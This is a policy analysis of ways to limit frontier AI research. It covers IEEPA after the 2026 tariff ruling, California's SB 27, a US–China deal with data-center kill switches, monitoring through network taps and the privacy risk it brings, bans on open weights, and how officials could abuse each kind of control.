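The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president restrict transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. President Trump used it to impose tariffs. In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorize peacetime tariffs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026).

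The Court based its decision on its reading that the power to "regulate . . . importation" does not include a power to tax imports (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* (King, Farah and Clark, 2026) reports that three justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress when a president claims a power of great economic or political importance.

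The ruling does not directly cover AI, and the three justices were not a majority. Still, a cap on research at some of the country's most valuable companies would raise the same objection, whether the president relied on IEEPA or the Defense Production Act. IEEPA also applies only to dealings in which foreigners have an interest, while much of the research a cap would limit takes place inside American companies. A president could more plausibly use IEEPA to stop those companies from working with particular foreign companies.

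Export controls, or at least the threat of government action, have already affected a model's release. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes how the government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back once the company promised more safeguards. But blocking a release does not stop a company from using the model for its own research, and could even free up chips for that research that would otherwise serve customers.

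### New laws, federal and state

Congress could settle most of these questions by passing a law that clearly authorizes a cap or a waiting period. Critics usually object that this takes too long. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's August post estimated four to six years from the start of the process to an enforceable rule, including one to two years for an agency to write it. Another pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the September 11 attacks. Congress can also save time by putting the numbers in the law itself, as California's SB 27 would do for its first limits.

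Audits may need a statute more than other measures do, because a company that lets auditors in voluntarily, as Anthropic did with METR, could withdraw its consent just as they were about to find a violation. Bank examiners have a legal right of access, so they do not depend on consent. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a government agency with the power to compel audits may need an act of Congress. IFP would have Congress start by requiring companies to report incidents and disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, and by protecting whistleblowers, none of which requires Congress to decide how fast AI should advance.

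States have general authority to regulate companies that do business within their borders, so California does not need to rely on a broad reading of a wartime statute to pass SB 27. The greater threat to the bill is pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state law. According to Just Security, business groups asked for this in 2025, arguing that differing state rules could "undermine America's innovation lead".

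The Great American AI Act would override state laws. If Congress did that without passing limits of its own, little would remain except the disputed presidential powers. Companies could also challenge SB 27 in court for burdening commerce between states. Even if the law survived, California could not negotiate with China, so a state cap could slow American companies but could not serve as the American side of an international deal.

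### Who decides what to allow?

Within the United States, Congress and the courts can settle disputes about which research is too dangerous. Two rival governments share no such institutions. Plan A explains in detail how they would monitor the use of each other's chips, but not how they would agree on which uses to allow.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan half a deal. In the plan's scenario, countries ban training methods that most of them consider unsafe, with votes "weighted by bargaining clout". In practice, that clout is whatever leverage the American president and Xi have in their heated argument over continual learning. The paper contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedure is supposed to produce different results than a pure contest of power would.

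The critic doubts that Plan A left out a decision procedure by accident. China would reject any procedure that reliably favored the United States, and the United States would reject any that reliably favored China. Neither would want other countries to hold the deciding vote. In the scenario, an international body called the Consortium also makes several very important decisions well, including pausing AI development at one point and keeping publicly released models bad at AI research. The critic asks whether this is a prediction of what powerful governments would do or only a hope.

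Kokotajlo defended leaving much of the deal to be worked out later, saying that the team had debated how much structure to include and thought it had chosen the best amount. The critic was not satisfied, because officials in Beijing and Washington might refuse to sign a deal with so much undecided.

In Cotra's reading, Plan A would settle what the rules are mainly through total research transparency. Public evidence would help, since officials could no longer dispute what a company had done. But in the scenario, both governments have the same evidence about continual learning and still disagree.

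A default rule that new training methods stay prohibited until both governments approve them might have settled that case. Neither government would need to threaten the other to block a method. The rule also avoids the problem of the deciding vote, and a mistaken ban is easier to reverse than a mistaken approval. But either country could veto a method merely because the other's companies were better at it. The governments could limit this by requiring written reasons for each veto and a new vote every few months.

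### Mutually assured compute destruction

If bargaining fails, Plan A relies on each country's ability to destroy the other's AI data centers. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this is a fail-safe and that the plan could do without it, but at greater risk. The fail-safe would apply only to data centers built after the deal began.

He argues that two countries that suspected each other of racing to superintelligence might fire missiles at each other's data centers anyway, which could start a world war. A built-in kill switch would disable the data centers with less violence. If one side had sabotaged the switches, the swapped locations in Mongolia and Canada would serve as a backup, because the owners would probably destroy their chips before the other country could seize them.

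The critic thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because dangerous AI projects are harder to detect than missiles. Radar stations in places such as Greenland and Siberia can detect incoming missiles, and each side knows that the other has this ability. A government would have no such clear sign that a country had begun a dangerous AI project, and might have to act on the opinions of experts who disagree.

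The time available for a decision also matters. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times more compute might make an intelligence explosion about three times as fast, compared with the fivefold estimate behind Davidson's argument. On Kokotajlo's estimate, an explosion in 2040 would take about four and a half days instead of 14 hours. Four days is long enough to use a kill switch, but probably not long enough for experts to settle a disagreement first.

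The critic also worries that a country might use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain by destroying both countries' chips. An unstable leader might do so in a crisis. Each government would accept a definite new vulnerability to its main rival in exchange for protection from a danger it might still consider uncertain.

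Making most responses temporary could reduce these risks. Since either country could halt the other's chips by withholding permission, the deal could let a government stop a single disputed data center for 30 days while inspectors investigated, and reserve destruction for a country that kept the inspectors out. This would give both sides an option between verbal protest and severe economic harm. A country could still use temporary halts as leverage in a trade dispute, so the agreement would also have to limit how often and on what grounds it could call one.

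A purely national cap does not need any of this. The American government can fine or prosecute a company that breaks the rules.

### What monitoring could expose

Under Plan A, nearly all AI chips would be in data centers that governments could monitor through network taps. A critic objects that officials could then read almost anything people asked AI. That power would be very broad if people used AI to run businesses, design products and plan political campaigns.

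Plan A's main protection is zero data retention, which means the company running a model does not store users' conversations.

| Type of use | Maximum H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed zero retention | 100,000 |
| Probabilistic zero retention | 100 million |
| No zero retention | 100 billion |

In the middle category, companies would presumably keep a random sample of conversations. If chips filled all three categories, guaranteed privacy would cover about one millionth of the world's AI compute, and the middle category about 0.1%. One hundred thousand H100-equivalents is roughly what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2023. More efficient models would let those chips serve more people, but the *AI 2040 transparency plan* allows full zero retention only for models behind the frontier.

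Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ordinary customer use would be watched no more closely than it is today. That is hard to reconcile with such small allowances, unless he means that companies already store most conversations. Many do, and some employees read them. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a shooter who killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier over descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the authorities, but the company decided not to.

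Plan A would still change governments' access to users' conversations. Today a government generally has to ask the company for a conversation, and the company can resist an improper request in court. With a tap that carries readable text, officials might not need to ask. The critic adds that Plan A has elaborate ways to stop countries from leaving the deal but nothing comparable to make them honor users' privacy. Kokotajlo accepts that governments could start with Plan A and later drop the privacy rules, but says they could do the same under any other plan. He also says Plan A would still work with far more private use than its current limits allow.

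The AI Futures Project recognizes that careless use of network taps could threaten privacy. It suggests having AI models do some of the auditing, because a company can erase an AI auditor's memory afterward. For a national cap, the simplest protection is to collect less data. An auditor can usually check customer use from the compute logs alone, and could request the text of a conversation only when there is evidence that the account is a cover for research.

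Rules on chips are much less intrusive than reading the data the chips process. Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's registration and inspection requirements to American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax, which burden factories and pharmacies without turning the country into a police state. Plan A's requirements would not apply to phones or laptops, at least at first, because training a single frontier model on consumer devices would take an estimated 5% to 10% of all such devices in the world. If production of these devices nearly doubled, governments might tax them or require designs that cannot train AI. The comparison with medicines is a good defense of tracking chips, but it does not answer the objection to reading their data.

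### Open weights and concentrated power

Plan A would also ban companies from training new open-weight models, starting around 2030. The authorities would not search people's computers for older ones. Astral Codex Ten suggests that little might be lost through the ban, because few companies would give away a model that cost $10 billion to train.

The critic values open weights because a medium-sized company can run them on its own servers and specialized providers can offer private access to everyone else. Most people never use such services, but the option protects them too, much as widespread encryption keeps its users from looking suspicious. One of Plan A's authors responded that without the ban, terrorists would probably eventually use open models to engineer a pandemic, though defenses might be good enough by then to prevent the worst.

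Plan A would ban open weights and offer open research instead. It predicts that by 2035 this would produce about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Users who distrusted one government could choose a model from another country. Astral Codex Ten is less confident about this, because American officials can make foreign companies block American customers. It also warns that a government might adopt the ban on open weights without the open research.

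A commenter extended this worry to every plan that limits AI while spreading power, arguing that the people carrying it out would have every reason to choose a nearly identical version in which they keep the power for themselves. Kokotajlo replied that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that several governments watching one another are much less dangerous than a single dictator.

Kokotajlo also argues that the alternatives to Plan A are worse, because a race could leave one company or government in sole control of superintelligence and a short American slowdown would keep the same few companies in front. He concedes that a full shutdown is the only alternative that could plausibly involve less surveillance. His comparison with the race is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but it depends on governments adopting the whole plan. If they left out open research or private use,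 the public could be worse off than it is now, with fewer models to choose from and more officials able to watch.

### Which limits are easiest to abuse?

Officials could misuse these controls to help a friendly company or punish one that had criticized them, even if they had no plans for a dictatorship. How easily they could do this depends largely on how much judgment the rules require.

| Control | What officials must judge | How they could play favorites |
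|---|---|---|
| Uniform research cap | Which jobs count as capabilities research | Question one company's records more closely |
| Waiting period | When a model counts as new, and what counts as research | Grant exemptions unevenly |
| Risk ceiling | How likely a company is to cause a catastrophe | Choose or pressure the assessors |
| Federal charter | Whether a company's plans are acceptable | Delay or refuse approval |
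| Licensed chips | Whether a company may keep computing | Withhold permission |

The AI Futures Project considers a compute cap the safer choice if the government is malicious, because the same percentage applies to every company. A company could still bribe officials to ignore hidden research, but investigators would have a number to check. With a risk ceiling, an assessor could favor a company by adjusting an estimate slightly, and the bias would be almost impossible to prove. A risk ceiling is still the project's first choice for safety if a competent government runs it.

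A uniform cap can still favor some companies over others. A 15% limit hurts a company with few customers more than one that can use its chips profitably right away, and the people drafting the law know which companies a spending test will cover. SB 27's quarterly adjustments would leave less room for favoritism if the bill required each adjustment to apply equally to all covered companies and to come with published reasons.

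Companies can also bend rules in their favor because they have more expertise and much more money than a regulator. Kokotajlo worries that a small group of officials could lack expertise or come to serve the industry. Companies could also influence private assessors who depend on them for work. The AI Futures Project suggests certifying assessors as governments approve college accreditors, or using staff from rival companies. Rivals would gladly report a competitor's recklessness, but they would share its dislike of strict rules for the whole industry. A mix of government examiners and outside assessors, none of them chosen or paid by the company under review, would probably be harder to capture than either group alone.

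Plan A's main safeguard against a biased regulator is open research. If officials punished one company and ignored another that was doing the same thing, outsiders could compare the records and judges could see whether the decision was reasonable. If American companies were training a political bias into their models and auditors had missed or shared it, outsiders might also object.

A national risk ceiling would lack the protection of full openness, which the AI Futures Project recommends only as part of an international deal. Congress would need to provide a substitute. It could give a court access to the confidential evidence and the power to overturn decisions quickly, require the regulator to report to both parties' leaders, and make the law expire unless Congress renewed it.

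IFP advises against creating a regulatory system that someone is likely to abuse. This risk is a reason to begin with uniform rules, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because officials already use broad discretion against AI companies, as the Fable ban and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show. A new law could reduce that discretion if it replaced such interventions with published limits that companies could challenge in court. If it only added to officials' existing powers, they would have another way to pressure a company they disliked.
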